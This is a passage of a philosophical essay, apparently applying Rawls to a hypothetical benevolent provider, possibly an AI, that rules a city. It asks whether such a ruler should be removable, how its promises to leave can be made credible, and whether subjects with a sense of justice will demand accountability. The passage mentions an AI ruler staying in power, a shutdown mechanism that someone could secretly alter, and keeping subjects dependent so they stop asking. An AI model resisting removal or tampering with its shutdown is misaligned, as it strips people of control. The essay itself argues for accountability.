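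Voters might dismiss an excellent provider after one bad winter, and if the city depended on it for clean water, the mistake could kill people. That is a good reason to make removal slow, for instance by requiring two votes a year apart and an orderly transfer, but a poor reason to make it impossible. If well-informed subjects would nearly always keep the provider, it gives up little by letting them decide. If they would not, it stays in power only because they can't decide, and it can no longer claim to rule with their approval.

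### A promise to leave that nobody can enforce

Rawls allows a society to restrict liberty for the sake of liberty only when this is necessary for everyone to enjoy equal liberties in due course. The temporary provider therefore has to show that the city couldn't yet sustain political liberty and that the provider's rule is removing the obstacle.

The provider might be able to justify its rule at the founding. Suppose the first settlers had just fled a civil war in which they fought on opposite sides. They had no judges whom both sides trusted, and an early election would probably have restarted the fighting. Twelve years later, their children attend school together, and subjects from both sides jointly run the courts. The provider's justification no longer holds, although eighteen years of its thirty-year term remain.

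Temporary rule could be worse without a fixed end date. A provider that promised to leave when its subjects were ready would also judge whether they were ready, and it could always find something more for them to learn. Colonial governments used this argument so often that in 1960 the United Nations General Assembly declared that inadequate preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". A better promise would set a latest date for leaving and let a panel of subjects bring it forward.

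Rulers do sometimes keep promises of this kind. In 1934 the United States promised the Philippines independence after a ten-year transition, and granted it in 1946, after a war and a Japanese occupation. Filipinos could not vote in American elections, but many American farmers and trade unions also wanted independence for the islands, because it would reduce competition from Philippine sugar and workers. Pakistan's military ruler Pervez Musharraf, who had much more to lose by keeping his word, promised in 2003 to give up command of the army by the end of 2004 but kept it until 2007.

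Subjects should therefore look for acts that an insincere provider would have strong reason to avoid. Suppose there are twenty possible providers, ten sincere and ten pretending, and subjects think each is equally likely to be theirs. All ten sincere providers would hand over each institution on time. Eight of the pretenders would hand over the courts, because courts that can't hear cases against a provider don't threaten it. Only one pretender would hand over the power stations and the means of switching it off.

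- Eighteen of the twenty hand over the courts on time, and ten of those are sincere. Seeing the courts change hands raises the chance that the provider is sincere from 50 per cent to about 56.
- Eleven of the twenty hand over the power stations and the switch, and ten of those are sincere. Seeing this happen raises the chance from 50 per cent to about 91.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why twenty years of well-run training courses would be little evidence that the provider would leave on the last day. The provider could make its promise much more credible by giving up early whatever would let it stay. This would also make it accountable sooner, since subjects who held the switch could remove the provider before its term ended.

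The training itself may have a similar effect if the provider is a family or a company board. As its subjects come to run more of the clinics and docks, a strike would hurt the provider more if it refused to leave in the thirtieth year. A family that meant to stay would therefore be foolish to train them so well. An AI system that needed no human help could ignore a strike.

Engineers could, however, build such a system to shut down on the promised date. If nobody could alter the shutdown mechanism, the subjects would hardly need to rely on the promise, though they would still have no say before then. But someone has to maintain the mechanism for thirty years, and anyone who could secretly alter it could extend the system's rule indefinitely.

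If the provider broke its promise, it would publicly wrong people who had prepared for self-government, and their resentment could strengthen their sense of justice. The breach could also convince them that public promises are worthless and make them slower to trust any later government.

### Whether a sense of justice turns subjects against the provider's rule

According to *A Theory of Justice*, a sense of justice appears in at least two ways. People accept the just institutions that have benefited them and do their part. They are also willing to work for just institutions where none exist, and to reform existing ones when justice requires it. This willingness creates a dilemma for any ruler that wants to govern well, permanently and unaccountably. Either its subjects don't acquire a sense of justice, and its rule has failed them in something important, or they do, and they try to make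 the ruler accountable.

People under benevolent AI rule may never acquire a sense of justice, but this is far from certain. Frederick Douglass, the members of Solidarity and the protesters in Hong Kong all came to demand rights that their rulers had denied them. Some of the provider's subjects would probably stay within the morality of authority all their lives, as some people do everywhere. But it would be surprising if nobody moved beyond it in a city of a million people with a free press and fair courts.

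Even if many of them acquire a sense of justice, they need not all become campaigners on Rawls's account. He says that they will work for just institutions "or at least not oppose" them, and he limits the duty to create such institutions to cases where the personal sacrifice is not too great. The clerk Daniel might think the provider ought to be removable and still spend his evenings with his family, because he sees no chance of success. He meets Rawls's condition as long as he doesn't obstruct the people who do campaign. A sense of justice could therefore be widespread in a city where few people campaign, although this would be hard to tell from outside.

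It also matters what people think justice is. The nurse wants the clinics to treat the sickest first and has no particular views about voting. She may still face the dilemma, even though she cares about justice and doesn't want to change the government, because her principle gives her a reason to care who controls the clinics. She wants them to keep treating the sickest first next year and after the provider's next retraining. If the provider began to favour its most loyal subjects, she would want somebody to be able to stop it. She can therefore come to want accountability as a safeguard for what she already values, without first accepting Rawls's claim that political liberty belongs to justice itself.

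A defender can reply that if fair clinics are what matters, the nurse should support whatever arrangement most reliably keeps them fair, and that might be an unremovable provider. Informed subjects could study its record, read its critics, compare it with the democracies they know from history, and conclude that it is the best arrangement available. They might even prefer it to be unremovable, to protect their decision from their own future moods, as a legislature does when it makes a central bank independent because it doesn't trust itself before elections. Subjects who reasoned this way would accept the provider on principle and have nothing to reform.

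Their reasoning is coherent, and people who followed it could have a sense of justice. They would stop supporting the provider if the evidence changed, unlike the nun's cousin Paul, who obeys because he thinks God appointed the ruler. But they would need to be able to notice the change and act on it. Voters can end a central bank's independence by electing a legislature that changes the law, but the provider would keep its power even if its subjects stopped approving of it. People who support the provider because it is fair have a strong reason to want its power to depend on its staying fair.

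Whether a provider is the "best available" also depends on the alternatives, which the provider largely controls. A silent provider that has trained nobody to govern for thirty years may be better than any government its subjects could form tomorrow. They would be right to accept it for now, but also to complain that it had left them no alternative. A provider that had trained them, and that they still preferred, would have a much stronger claim. It would also have less need to be unremovable, since competent subjects are less likely to dismiss it foolishly and better able to cope if they do.

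Suppose that after a year of open debate in a city of a million, 92 per cent of subjects accept permanent rule and 8 per cent want a vote. The majority can bind themselves, but they would also bind the 80,000 who disagree and everyone born later. Democratic majorities also bind dissenters when they pass laws, but those who lose can try again, as the Jehovah's Witnesses did over the compulsory flag salute. Under permanent rule, even if the dissenters grew to 60 per cent, they could only ask the provider to reconsider.

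Subjects might begin as the women of Kazanistan did, who argued from an idea of justice that the authorities already professed and persuaded the judges. If the consulting provider had published the principle that everyone's interests count equally and that nobody should depend on another's favour, subjects could ask how its own position was consistent with the second part. It would have to answer the objection or show that the principle didn't apply to it. Rawls doesn't say whether Kazanistan's rulers would accept such an argument against their own monopoly on office, but he thinks a decent society that others treat with respect may become more liberal over time by its own efforts.

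The dilemma is therefore much more serious for a provider that wants to rule permanently than for one willing to leave. A benevolent ruler that hopes its subjects will become just should expect some of them to ask for the power to remove it, and should treat the request as a sign that their upbringing went well. It could refuse for a time if it had reasons they could check, such as a real danger of civil war. If it never intended to agree, it would have to hope that they stopped asking, and the surest ways to make them stop would be to keep them dependent, uninformed or unsure of their own judgement.
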